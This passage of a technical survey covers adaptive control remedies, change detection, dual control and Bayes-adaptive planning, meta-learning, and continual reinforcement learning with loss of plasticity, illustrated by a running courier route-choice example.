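Projection keeps the gain within limits the designer sets in advance. If the limit is 5, the drift stops there, well below 16.2, and leaves a deviation of 0.5/(5 − 1) = 0.125. But the designer must know the right limits. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues prove in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013) that projection keeps a one-variable loop bounded for a class of neglected dynamics that includes the Rohrs counterexample. Earlier responses to Rohrs were mostly qualitative or local, and many relied on persistent excitation, whereas this proof holds for any bounded command.

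Their theorem requires the gain limit to be high enough for every plant in a known range, but low enough that a controller fixed at the limit would be stable for all of them despite the neglected dynamics. If a lies between −2 and 2 and the actuator is the one above, the limit must lie between 3 and 12.8. The theorem therefore assumes that a robust fixed controller exists. In this setting, adaptation helps the plant follow the reference model more closely, but the designer could achieve stability without it.

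The guarantee is also loose. Suppose the limit is 5, projection starts to slow the gain at 4, g is 1, and the reference model's output stays between −1 and 1. The proof's bound on the tracking error is then more than 160. The actual error may be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

A dead zone switches off adaptation while the deviation is small. If the gain k changes only when |x| is above 0.5, −x² + dx is negative whenever k is changing, so V cannot grow then. The designer must know how large the disturbance can be, and deviations of up to 0.5 can persist even when there is no disturbance.

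Leakage constantly pulls the gain back towards 0:

k' = g x² − σk

With σ = 0.01, the gain settles at about 3.6 and the deviation at 0.19. Leakage requires no limit on a or d, but it discards correct knowledge along with errors. If there is no disturbance, the gain falls to a, and x settles at √(σa/g) = 0.1 instead of going to 0. Machine learning researchers use a similar method, regularization, to keep a model's parameters small. Vernade and colleagues note that, in general, projection and leakage keep the parameters bounded but may leave errors that depend on unknown quantities, such as a in √(σa/g).

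Normalization divides each update by the size of the signals, for example

k' = g x²/(1 + x²)

so that a sudden large deviation can't throw the gain far off. It makes adaptation slower just when the deviation is largest. It also does little against slow drift, because the denominator is close to 1 when x is small, so designers combine it with one of the other methods.

All of these remedies give up some accuracy or adaptability for safety, and most require the designer to know something about the plant beforehand. Recent research tries to reduce these limitations. Vernade and colleagues give the example of deadzone-adapted disturbance suppression, a method that allows arbitrarily small errors even when the plant's parameters are very uncertain.

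### Adaptation beneath a learned policy

The Half-Cheetah experiment by Vernade and colleagues shows how much engineers may have to change an adaptive controller to make it work on a complicated machine. When the joint damping was halved, the learned policy could not handle the change alone, but an adaptive layer compensated for it.

The policy in this version chooses target angles for the joints, and a low-level controller turns them into forces. The researchers first tried a low-level controller with fixed gains. Before the change, it performed as well as the original policy, and afterwards only slightly better, so choosing angles was not enough. They then recorded 200,000 steps of this controller on the original robot and fitted a linear model to each joint to create a reference model. They used the adaptive layer to try to make the altered joints behave like the recorded ones.

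The standard update law would not have worked here, and they made several changes:

- They adapted only the gain that multiplies a joint's speed, which is the one that can compensate for a change in damping.
- They used an adaptation gain of 10⁻⁷, because larger values caused instability in such a nonlinear system.
- They kept the adapted gain between −0.3 and 0.3, which is a simple form of projection.
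- They reset the reference model to the robot's actual state at every step. A linear model cannot reproduce feet striking the ground, so the usual tracking error would have become too large to be informative.

After the last change, the controller compares the robot's path only with the model's prediction for the next step, and no longer with the model's path. Vernade and colleagues acknowledge that this invalidates the guarantees for linear plants. The evidence that the combination is stable therefore comes from the simulation.

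The test also suited the method, because the researchers knew that only the damping would change and adapted the one gain that could correct it. If a leg had become heavier or the ground slippery, the same layer might not have been able to match the original behaviour. The experiment shows that a fixed policy can keep working after some changes if a faster controller compensates for them.

### Detecting changes during ordinary control

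The update laws above adjust continuously and don't try to detect when the plant has changed. Madhusudanarao and Singh (2026), in *Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation*, combine a self-tuning regulator with a test for change points. They measure regret by the part of the output that the controller could have cancelled:

Σ (y(t+1) − w(t+1))²

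where w is the unavoidable noise. With C changes in T steps, they prove that this regret grows at most in proportion to (C + 1) log T, with high probability. In a bandit, even one or two changes can force a regret of about √T.

The difference is in what the learner sees. A courier must occasionally take the other route to find out whether it has improved. A regulator receives evidence about its plant from ordinary operation, because a correct controller leaves nothing in the output except noise. Take the plant

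y(t+1) = 0.8y(t) + u(t) + w(t+1)

The ideal input is −0.8y, which makes the output equal to w. If the coefficient falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the old controller produces y(t+1) = −0.6y(t) + w(t+1), and the average squared output rises by 56%.

Their algorithm, PIECE-CD, uses this in four steps:

1. Apply random inputs for a while and estimate the plant from the results.
2. Control the plant with these estimates and refine them after every step, but keep the inputs close to those of the initial estimate so that the test remains reliable.
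3. At regular intervals, record the squared output and average the latest m records.
4. If the average exceeds the noise variance by more than half of the smallest increase that the designer wants to detect, discard the estimates and return to the first step.

The random inputs provide the excitation that the regulator's ordinary operation may lack. An extended version also covers changes that would make the plant unstable under the old controller, using an additional alarm based on the size of the inputs the controller computes.

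The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The designer must know the noise variance, limits on the noise, and a set of plants that includes any that may occur. Each plant in the set must be stable without control and have stable zeros. Each change of plant must raise the squared output by at least a known amount, and the changes must be far enough apart for the controller to detect each one and learn the new plant. The inputs the ideal controller needs must also stay within the actuator's limits, at least after an initial period.

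As with MASTER, the constants are a problem. The proof sets the number of records to

m = 512 (B⁴/Δ²) log(4T²/δ)

where B is a limit on the size of the outputs, Δ is the smallest increase to detect, and δ is a small probability of error. In the example, suppose the noise is evenly spread between two limits and δ is 0.005. The formula then calls for about 25 million records, and the proof requires them to be four steps apart. A controller that makes 100 decisions a second would need more than 11 days to fill the window once. A shorter window might work well in practice, but the proof wouldn't cover it.

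The logarithmic rate also depends on the controller's objective. PIECE-CD does not penalize large inputs within the limits, so the ideal output is pure noise and any excess indicates error. If the controller must also save energy, the ideal output is no longer pure noise, and Madhusudanarao and Singh note that the best achievable regret for an unknown plant is then about √T, even if the plant never changes.

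## Choosing actions for the information they bring

A courier who sees only the results of the route taken may have to accept a late delivery today to learn something that will prevent late deliveries in the future. Each action both earns a reward and changes what the learner knows. *Dual control theory. I* (Feldbaum, 1960) introduced the name dual control for choosing actions with both effects in mind.

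### Caution and probing

Annaswamy and Fradkov describe two components of Feldbaum's ideal controller. Probing means disturbing the plant to learn about it, and caution means holding back while its response is uncertain. The two often conflict, as a small example shows. Take the plant

s' = s + bu + noise

where u is the input and b is an unknown gain. Suppose the deviation s is 1, the controller's best estimate of b is 0.5, and the estimate has a variance of 25, so b could easily be 5 or −5.

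A certainty-equivalent controller treats 0.5 as the true value and applies u = −2, which would remove the deviation exactly. But if b is really 5.5, the next deviation is 1 − 11 = −10. Leaving out the noise, the squared deviation at the next step is 100 on average. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, compare this with a cautious controller, which minimizes the expected squared deviation given the uncertainty about b. For this plant its rule is

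u = −μs/(μ² + σ²)

where μ is the estimate of b and σ² its variance. The input is then only −0.02, and the expected squared deviation is 0.99, barely better than doing nothing.

The controller also learns almost nothing about b from such a small input. If the noise variance is 1, one observation reduces the variance of the estimate from σ² to σ²/(1 + u²σ²). The cautious input reduces it from 25 to 24.8, so the controller faces nearly the same problem at the next step and may never learn enough to act. Engineers call this the turn-off phenomenon. The certainty-equivalent input reduces the variance to 0.25, but it isn't chosen for that purpose and it risks a large control error.

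A dual controller takes into account how the current input will improve later ones. It needs to look at least two steps ahead, since on the last step there is no later input to improve and the cautious rule is optimal. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, simulated seven two-step problems of this kind, with 10,000 runs for each input they tested. In one, the best estimate of the gain was 0, so the certainty-equivalent controller and three others applied no input at first, learned nothing and had an average cost of 24.10. The best first input, 1.67, reduced the average cost to 17.60.

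Probing made a large difference only in that problem. In five of the other six, the best first input was smaller than the certainty-equivalent one, so caution mattered more than probing. Bar-Shalom and Tse's approximate dual controller did well in the problem that required probing, with a cost of 18.70, but a simpler cautious controller beat it in all the others. The problems had only two steps, though, which left little time to benefit from an experiment.

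In some problems, probing has no value. In the Kalman filter for journey times, the uncertainty depends only on the volatility and the noise, so nothing the courier does can reduce it faster. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) explains that a control has no "dual effect" if past inputs do not influence the remaining uncertainty. An unknown gain creates a dual effect, as does a sensor whose accuracy depends on the state of the controlled system.

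### Updating a belief

To plan how to gain information, a learner has to represent what it does not know. A belief state is a probability distribution over the possible hidden conditions of the environment. The learner updates this distribution after each observation.

Suppose the courier knows that one of routes A and B is good, with an on-time probability of 0.8, and that the other has a probability of 0.3. Each night the routes swap with probability h, the hazard rate. If b is the probability in the evening that A is the good route, the update has two steps:

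1. The routes may swap overnight, so by morning the probability is m = (1 − h)b + h(1 − b).
2. If the courier takes route A and the parcel is late, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of 0.2m/(0.2m + 0.7(1 − m)). If the parcel is punctual, 0.8 and 0.3 replace 0.2 and 0.7.

Suppose a traffic report has made the courier 99% sure that A is the good route, but every parcel sent by A from then on is late:

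| Late parcels in a row | Belief in A if h = 0 | Belief in A if h = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.08 |

The courier who assumes no change needs four late parcels before B looks better, while the one who assumes a hazard rate of 0.1 needs two. Both apply Bayes' rule correctly, and only their assumptions differ. The faster response also causes more false alarms, because on a good route the probability that two given parcels in a row are late is 0.04, compared with 0.0016 for four.

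The hazard rate also limits how sure the courier can become. With h = 0.1, even an endless run of punctual parcels never raises the evening belief above 0.94, because the routes may have swapped the night before. The learner needs no separate learning rate, because the belief update determines how much weight old evidence keeps.

### Making the belief part of the state

The courier's belief changes according to known rules, even though the condition of the roads is hidden. A planner can therefore treat the belief as part of the state. The result is a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, whose states are pairs (s,b) of an ordinary state and a belief, often called hyperstates. Its Bellman equation is

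V(s,b) = max over a of { r(s,b,a) + γ Σ p(s'|s,b,a) V(s',b') }

Here r and p are averages over everything the learner considers possible, and b' is the belief after the next observation. Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019) point out in *VariBAD* that the unknown rules in this process are constant within a task. If the rules change, the belief must be about a condition that can change, as in the courier's update with a hazard rate.

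Suppose the courier now has a route with a known on-time probability of 0.5 and could try another. The other route has a 0.3 probability of being good, with an on-time probability of 0.8. Otherwise, its on-time probability is 0.3. That averages to 0.45, so trying it means 0.05 fewer on-time parcels on average. A single trip shows the courier whether the route is good, and we assume for now that this never changes.

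With γ = 0.9, always taking the sure route is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. After scouting, the courier can choose the better route for ever, which is worth 8 if the new route is good and 5 if it is not. Scouting first is therefore worth

0.45 + 0.9 × (0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 5) = 5.76

The courier should scout to maximize expected reward, even without a bonus for exploring. A courier who already knew the condition would average 5.9, so not knowing it at the start lowers the average by 0.14.

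*A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that an optimal policy explores only to reduce uncertainty that affects future returns. If the new route's on-time probability were either 0.4 or 0.1, the courier would never scout it, however uncertain its condition, because the sure route would be better in either case.

The policy is optimal only on average over the prior, the belief the learner starts with. The decision to scout is not very sensitive to the prior, since scouting is worthwhile whenever the prior probability of a good route is above about 0.06. But a courier who wrongly considers a good route impossible will never find it.

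### Why exact solutions are rare

The Bayes-adaptive process turns an unknown environment into a known but very large one. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that the number of hyperstates grows exponentially with the planning horizon. Two routes with two possible results each give four possible outcomes a day, and so about 10¹⁸ possible histories over 30 days. If the on-time probabilities are fixed, the order of the results does not matter, and the courier needs to distinguish only 5,456 combinations of counts. In a changing environment, the order matters, so a planner can't merge histories this way.

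Continuous problems have a further difficulty. In the plant with the unknown gain, the best second input depends on the new estimate of b, which depends in a complicated way on the first input and its result. Klenske and Hennig show that even with two steps, the expected cost has no closed form. They could estimate it by simulation, but they knew of no continuous problem with a longer horizon that had been solved this way.

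There are exceptions. *Minimax Optimal Adaptive Control for Systems on Cones* (Rantzer, 2025) solves some dual control problems exactly by planning for the worst case instead of the average. *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson, 2026) studies a problem in which the belief consists of an estimate m and its variance P (a vector and a matrix if there are several parameters). The proof uses the fact that, whatever the input, the average of m² + P after an observation equals its value before. In the earlier example this sum is 25.25, so if an experiment reduces P to 0.25, the average of m² afterward will be 25.

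Wang and colleagues used this to prove that the Bellman equation has a unique solution among functions that grow no faster than this sum, and that standard algorithms converge to it. Their result covers unbounded costs, whereas Kiefer and Nyarko's earlier exact theory of this problem assumed bounded costs. More general theories already allowed unbounded costs but did not directly provide this uniqueness result. However, Wang and colleagues replaced the bell-curve noise in the belief update with a simpler random variable that has the same mean and variance, and they left open how close the two solutions are. Their convergence proof also does not guarantee that the computation is fast.

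### Certainty equivalence, optimism and posterior sampling

Practical methods avoid planning over beliefs. For the scouting problem in which the condition never changes, three common ones give the following results:

| Method | How it treats the new route | What the courier does | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | As its average, 0.45 | Never scouts | 5 |
| Posterior sampling | As good with probability 0.3 | Scouts with probability 0.3 each day | 5.62 |
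| Optimism | As good as it could plausibly be, 0.8 | Scouts at once | 5.76 |

Certainty equivalence works better in control than this suggests. Umenberger and Schön (2020), in *Optimistic robust linear quadratic dual control*, cite a proof by Mania and colleagues that it achieves nearly optimal regret for linear plants with quadratic costs. They add that it can't be relied on to stabilize the plant when the uncertainty is large. Certainty equivalence also needs data with enough variation, and good control tends to remove that variation.

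Optimistic learners produce this variation by favouring whatever they know least about. *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026) does this for linear plants with quadratic costs by adding a bonus for exploration, so the computation stays about as simple as ordinary controller design. But an optimistic learner ignores how unlikely the good case is. If the new route were good with probability 0.01, an optimistic courier would still scout it, and the value would fall from 5 to 4.83.

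Posterior sampling applies Thompson sampling to whole environments. It draws one environment from the current belief and acts as if it were real. This takes much less computation than planning over beliefs, but the exploration can be inefficient. Zintgraf and colleagues illustrate this with an agent searching a grid for a hidden goal in episodes of 15 steps. A Bayes-optimal agent searches the possible squares systematically, and from the second episode on it does as well as an agent that knew the goal from the start. Posterior sampling picks one possible square, goes straight there, then picks another, often crossing squares it has already visited, and it needs six episodes to do as well.

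Klenske and Hennig argue that neither exploration bonuses nor posterior sampling accounts for how an action will change the learner's later beliefs. They consider this omission most serious when a controller has only one continuous run and cannot reset the plant to a known state. An alternative is to design a separate experiment, as Venkatasubramanian, Köhler and colleagues (2023) do in *Sequential learning and control*. They apply a mixture of sine waves to the plant, then switch to a robust controller. They choose the strength of each wave so that the data will be informative enough for the controller to meet its performance target with high probability. Their method assumes that the plant's parameters do not change between the experiment and the control phase.

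### Information that goes out of date

The value of scouting depends on how long the information stays true. Suppose that each night, with probability q, the new route's condition is redrawn at random, with a 0.3 chance of being good. If the courier finds the route good, it will be good k days later with probability

0.3 + 0.7(1 − q)^k

For simplicity, suppose the courier can learn the condition only from the scouting trip, not from later deliveries. If the condition never changes, scouting gains an average of 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.09 parcels on each later day.

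With q = 0.5, a route that was good today is good tomorrow with probability 0.65. Its on-time probability is then 0.625, which is 0.125 better than the sure route. On the second day the advantage is 0.0375, and on the third the sure route is better again. Since the courier finds the route good only 30% of the time, the total expected gain is 0.3 × (0.125 + 0.0375), or about 0.049. This is slightly less than the 0.05 lost on the scouting trip, so scouting is no longer worthwhile.

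| Nightly probability of a redraw | Days a good report stays useful | Total gain from scouting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All | 0.09 a day |
| 0.1 | 18 | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.049 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The break-even point depends on the assumption that later trips reveal nothing. If every trip on the new route revealed the route's condition, the courier could stay while it was good and leave when it became bad. With q = 0.5, scouting would then gain about 0.107, enough to make it worthwhile again, and it would remain worthwhile until q exceeded about 0.64. Under either assumption, exploration is not worthwhile if conditions change fast enough.

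Thompson sampling does not take this into account, as the example of the dealer's coin showed. It would choose the new route on 30% of days on average, however fast the condition changes, because each day there is a 30% chance that the route is good. *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2022) shows how much this can lose. Suppose heads pays a dollar, the dealer redraws with probability 0.99 before each toss, and the alternative is a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. Thompson sampling then earns at most 75 cents a toss on average, while always choosing the alternative earns 99 cents. If there are enough of the changing coins and only 1% of the replacements always land heads, Thompson sampling earns at most 2 cents.

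Discounting, sliding windows and change detection do not solve this problem. They give the learner better estimates of current rewards, but they leave it exploring options whose rewards will soon change. Liu and colleagues propose predictive sampling instead, which works as follows at each step:

1. Draw a possible sequence of all future rewards from the current belief.
2. Calculate the average reward each option would have now if that sequence were true.
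3. Choose the option with the highest average.

If the new route's condition never changes, a long sequence of future results reveals today's condition, and predictive sampling chooses exactly as Thompson sampling does. If the condition is redrawn every night, future results reveal nothing about today's condition, so the average is always 0.45 and the courier never tries the route. The courier also never tries it at any nightly redraw probability above about 0.7.

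Liu and colleagues prove that predictive sampling is nearly optimal in a game in which Thompson sampling does almost as badly as possible. It also earned more reward than Thompson sampling in all the changing environments they simulated. But it is a shortcut that doesn't calculate whether a particular experiment is worth the reward given up, and it requires a model of how rewards change. Liu and colleagues provide an exact, efficient version for one class of bandits and an approximation for another.

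### Learning the update in advance

A designer may not be able to write down the belief update, let alone plan with it. Meta-learning trains a neural network on many related tasks so that it learns to adapt to a new one. The network receives the actions, observations and rewards so far and keeps a summary in its memory. Training favours summaries that lead to good predictions or high rewards across the tasks, so the summary can come to serve as a belief state. After training, the parameters can stay fixed while the memory, and therefore the behaviour, changes with experience.

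VariBAD, a method by Zintgraf and colleagues, makes this belief explicit. One network turns the agent's experience into a probability distribution over a short list of numbers that describes the task. During training, a second network learns to predict past and future states and rewards from this description, which forces the description to capture how the task works. The policy receives both the current state and the distribution, so the agent can behave differently when it is uncertain about the task. In the search for the hidden goal, variBAD matched the fully informed agent from the third episode, while the Bayes-optimal agent did so from the second and posterior sampling from the sixth. These results are averages over 20 training runs in a very small environment.

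Networks can learn to allow for change in the same way. In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) trained several types of network, including transformers (the type behind most language models), to predict sequences whose rules switched at unmarked points. The networks' predictions closely matched those of known Bayes-optimal algorithms, as if they were inferring when the last switch had happened and what the current rules were. This is good evidence that a network with fixed parameters can approximate an update with a hazard rate. But the networks only made predictions, so they did not have to decide whether information was worth what they would give up to get it.

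Engineers can also prescribe the structure of a language model's update instead of hoping that training produces it. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) describes a language-model agent built on posterior sampling, which maintains beliefs about its environment, draws one possibility and acts as if it were true. In the experiments, the agent retained the original algorithm's efficient exploration. But that algorithm assumes a single unknown Markov decision process, so the result does not show that such an agent would stop exploring options whose rewards change too quickly.

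A language model's beliefs are also hard to infer from its outputs. *Position* (2026), which argues that systems coordinating several AI agents should follow Bayesian principles, points out that a model can be uncertain about its next word but confident about the answer, or the reverse. Word probabilities are therefore not a reliable substitute for a belief about the task.

### When the training tasks leave out the change

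A network that learns its update from training tasks also learns how much change to expect. If the rules never change within a training task, the best update for those tasks has a hazard rate of 0. The more closely the network approximates this update, the more slowly it will respond if the rules change later.

The courier example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the courier starts undecided between A and B, assumes the routes never change, and delivers 80 parcels on time and 20 late over 100 days on route A. The odds that A is the good route are now more than 10²³ to 1. If the routes swap and the courier stays on A, B will look better only after about 92 more days of typical results. If the courier instead assumes a hazard rate of 0.1, two late parcels in a row are always enough to make B look better. A network that had learned the no-change update perfectly would make the same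 mistake as the first courier, and with fixed parameters it could not learn to forget faster. Real networks might recover sooner, for example because their memory is limited, but only by departing from the update that was optimal in training.

Designers can include changes in the training tasks, as Genewein and colleagues did, but they have to guess what kinds of change will occur and how often. Assuming too high a hazard rate makes the learner abandon good options after a little bad luck. An unexpected kind of change can be worse, because the learner's belief may have no way to represent it. If roadworks cut the on-time probability of both routes to 0.3, a courier who is certain that one of them is good will keep switching between the two. The truth is not among the possibilities the courier considers, a failure of realizability that more deliveries will not correct.

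## Agents that never finish learning

An agent with fixed parameters can adapt only to the kinds of change that its training or its designer anticipated. An agent that keeps updating its parameters might handle other kinds, but its learning has no natural end. In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) object to researchers' usual view of learning as finding a solution, after which the agent can stop. They use the term continual reinforcement learning for problems in which the best agents never stop learning.

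### The definition

Abel and colleagues start with a basis, which is a set of fixed behaviours. Each behaviour is a complete rule for choosing actions from the history so far. A learning rule selects one behaviour from the basis after every new experience, and the agent acts as that behaviour prescribes. The agent "reaches" the basis if it might at some point stop switching. In symbols, agent λ reaches the basis if there are a possible history h and a behaviour b in the basis such that

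λ(hh') = b(hh') for every possible continuation h'

where λ(h) is the agent's probability of choosing each action after history h. A problem belongs to continual reinforcement learning if none of the best agents reaches the basis. "Best" means best among a specified set of allowed agents, by a specified measure such as average reward.

Suppose the courier's basis has two behaviours, always taking route A and always taking route B. If the routes never change, a courier can find the better one, stay on it and average 0.8 punctual parcels a day. At least one of the best couriers therefore stops learning, so the problem is not continual, because the definition requires all the best agents to keep learning for ever. This is true even though another courier might do equally well on average while still trying the other route less and less often.

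If the routes instead swap each night with probability 0.01, a courier who settles on one route for good does worse in the long run than one who follows the swaps. All the best couriers keep switching, so the problem is continual.

Abel and colleagues ran a similar test with Q-learning. At each step, their grid world had a 0.001 probability of switching at random among 10 Markov decision processes, each with a different best policy. One learner kept its learning rate at 0.1, while the other reduced its rate to zero over time. Averaged over 250 runs, the learner with the constant rate earned more reward, which the researchers call unsurprising.

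### How much depends on the basis

The courier's problem stops being continual if the basis is enlarged to include the best rule for maintaining a belief about the routes and choosing between them at this swap rate. The basis can include that rule because it is itself a fixed function of the history. A courier who follows it from the first day has already reached the basis, even though the roads, the deliveries and the courier's choices are the same as before. Abel and colleagues prove that nearly every continual problem stops being continual under some other basis. The only exception is when every allowed agent is either in the basis or among the best.

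Whether a problem is continual also depends on which agents are allowed. If the firm employs only couriers who pick one route and never change it, the best of them is in the original basis, so the problem is again not continual.

Even an agent that ignores all its experience can be described as a continual learner. For example, a courier takes route A every day, and the basis contains two behaviours: "A on odd days, B on even days" and the reverse. We can describe the courier as switching between these behaviours every day and never settling on either, because neither alone produces route A every day. Abel and colleagues prove that, for any agent, there are infinitely many bases that do not contain the agent but through which it appears to be searching.

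They anticipate the complaint that this makes the definition empty. They suspect that any definition of learning or convergence needs an arbitrary point of reference, and argue that engineering usually supplies one. When a designer chooses a neural network, the basis is all the possible settings of its weights, and the learning rule is gradient descent (the standard method of adjusting weights to reduce errors).

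This is a good answer for the designer, but it helps less with a finished system whose weights are fixed but whose memory changes, such as variBAD. That system has stopped learning if the basis is the set of possible weight settings, but not if the basis is the set of policies that ignore history. Abel and colleagues also prove that no general procedure can decide whether a given agent reaches a given basis.

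### Endless learning in a fixed world

The definition does not require the environment to change. Javed and Sutton's big world hypothesis (2024) suggests why an agent might need to keep learning even in an unchanging one. If the world is too large for the agent to represent, the agent can do better by continually fitting its limited memory to its present surroundings than by settling on a single compromise for the whole world.

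Suppose route A's on-time probability alternates between 0.8 and 0.3 every 12 weeks, while route B's is always 0.6. The cycle never changes, so a courier with a calendar and enough memory could learn it once and average 0.7. A courier who can remember only one number per route cannot represent the cycle. If this courier averages all past results, the estimate for route A is 0.55, so the courier settles on route B and gets 0.6. If the courier instead tracks recent results and takes 10 days to notice each change, the average is about 0.67, or 12 more on-time parcels every 24 weeks. This gain depends on conditions lasting long enough to be worth tracking. If route A's condition were redrawn every morning, averaging all past results would work just as well.

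Researchers have usually modelled a big world by limiting the agent's memory, computation or energy. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) consider such limits ad hoc and instead derive one by treating the agent as a program running inside its environment. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid in which each cell turns black or white according to its eight neighbours. The Game of Life can carry out any computation, so it could contain an agent. But any agent occupies a finite patch of the infinite grid, so the world is always bigger than the agent.

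They then propose an objective for such an agent, called interactivity:

interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour, given past behaviour)

Here K is the length of the shortest program that produces the behaviour. An agent that always does the same thing scores low because its behaviour is simple. An agent that acts at random also scores low, because its past does not help predict its future. A high score requires behaviour that is complex but predictable from experience.

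No program can compute K in general, so Lewandowski and colleagues approximate interactivity by comparing two predictors of the agent's behaviour. One stops learning now and the other continues, and the score is how much continued learning reduces the prediction error. They prove that if an agent pursuing this score stops learning, it does worse than it could have. This follows almost directly from the objective, since without further learning the two predictors are identical and the score is zero. The proof does not show that an agent pursuing ordinary reward must learn for ever. The courier's firm pays for punctual parcels, and whether endless learning makes more of them punctual depends on the roads.

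In the experiment, the agent observed only its own actions and tried to maximize interactivity. Deep networks with the usual nonlinear units failed to sustain it. Deep linear networks, which can compute only weighted sums of their inputs, sustained it and reached higher levels with more layers. So even if endless learning is worthwhile, a standard network may be unable to do it.

### Forgetting

Q-learning with a table updates one entry at a time without changing the others. A neural network uses the same weights for many situations, so training it on one can degrade what it has learned about another.

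For example, suppose a very small network predicts the on-time probability as w₁ at weekends and w₁ + w₂ on weekdays, with w₁ = 0.3 and w₂ = 0.5. It correctly predicts 0.3 at weekends and 0.8 on weekdays. The courier then works only weekends for a few months, during which the weekend probability rises to 0.8. Training raises w₁ to 0.8, so the weekday prediction becomes 1.3, an impossible probability, even though no weekday delivery contradicted the old prediction. Researchers call this kind of interference catastrophic forgetting when it destroys most of an earlier skill.

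Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, sort the remedies into three groups. Replay mixes stored experience from earlier tasks into the training data. Expansion adds new parts to the network. Regularization penalizes changes to weights that mattered before. The best-known example of regularization, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), trains the network to minimize

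loss on the current task + Σ (c/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ\*)²

where θᵢ\* is the value of weight i after an earlier task, Fᵢ measures how strongly the agent's choices in that task depended on the weight, and c sets the strength of the penalty.

Replay and expansion need more and more memory. Coursey and colleagues could not run replay reliably on two of their three benchmarks because it ran out of memory. EWC requires known boundaries between tasks, and as the protected tasks accumulate, it leaves the network less able to learn new ones.

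### Loss of plasticity

A network can also get worse at learning anything new, whether or not it remembers its old skills. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarizes work by Lyle and colleagues that identified three mechanisms behind this, which do not always occur together.

A unit can "die", meaning that its output is stuck at 0 and training no longer changes its weights. This can happen to a common type of unit, the ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a unit computes max(0, 2x − 5) and x is always between 0 and 1. Its output is always 0, and a slight change to its weights would not alter that. Gradient descent adjusts weights according to their effect on the error, so it never adjusts these.

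Weights can also grow so large that ordinary updates barely matter. A change of 0.01 is 10% of a weight of 0.1 but only 0.1% of a weight of 10. Finally, many units can respond in nearly the same way, so a large network supplies only a few distinct signals to learn from. Researchers measure this as a fall in the network's rank.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, gave the most systematic early demonstration with modern networks. They used photographs in 1,000 categories to make a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two categories apart, such as cats and houses. The tasks did not get harder. The networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly in the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a simple linear network, and sometimes worse.

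In another test, an 18-layer network learned 100 categories, five at a time, and kept training on the old ones so that forgetting would not distort the result. At first it was more accurate than a new network trained from scratch on the same categories. After 40 categories it fell further and further behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower.

They also trained a simulated ant-like robot with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. When the floor's friction changed every 2 million steps, PPO did well until the first change and then got worse with each new one. Even with constant friction, performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant was failing in every episode. A learner's data change as its behaviour changes, so it can lose plasticity even in a fixed environment.

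Their remedy, continual backpropagation, resets a tiny fraction of the least-used units to random values at each step. It worked best in most of the tests. Their results do not fully support their conclusion that gradient descent is not enough and that lasting learning requires a random component. L2 regularization has no random component. It constantly pulls the weights towards zero, much as leakage does in adaptive control, and with it the network kept improving over at least 5,000 photograph tasks. It was less successful on the ant with constant friction, where the weights became too small for the robot to settle into a good gait.

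### Remedies since 2024

Later work has produced more remedies than explanations. Some methods reset parts of the network, and others change its architecture or limit its weights. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) describes a 2025 method, ReGraMa, that chooses which units to reset by the size of their gradients rather than by their activity. The paper also criticizes most existing remedies for modifying the network without explaining why plasticity declines.

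The cause may lie partly in the earliest training. An agent that trains repeatedly on stored experience sees its first experiences more often than later ones and may fit them too closely. The economics survey cites an experiment by Nikishin and colleagues in which excessive updates during the first 100 steps lowered an agent's performance for hundreds of thousands of steps afterwards. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise finds that the loss is greatest very early in training, and that noisy observations make it worse. With periodic resets, plasticity dropped less after each reset, until almost none was lost between resets. With layer normalization added, which keeps the signals inside a network on a similar scale, plasticity still dropped after every reset.

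Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, found that the amount of randomness in PPO's actions significantly affects how much plasticity it loses. They add that researchers have found many measurements that accompany the loss but have not clearly identified its causes. A remedy that works on one benchmark may therefore fail on another for reasons nobody can yet predict.

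### Testing agents in larger worlds

Most earlier experiments used a small environment that the agent could see completely and changed it at set times. Tang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) show in *Forager* how small these environments can be, pointing out that the standard collection of Atari games needs only 128 bytes of working memory, while a well-known network that plays them has more than 1.7 million parameters.

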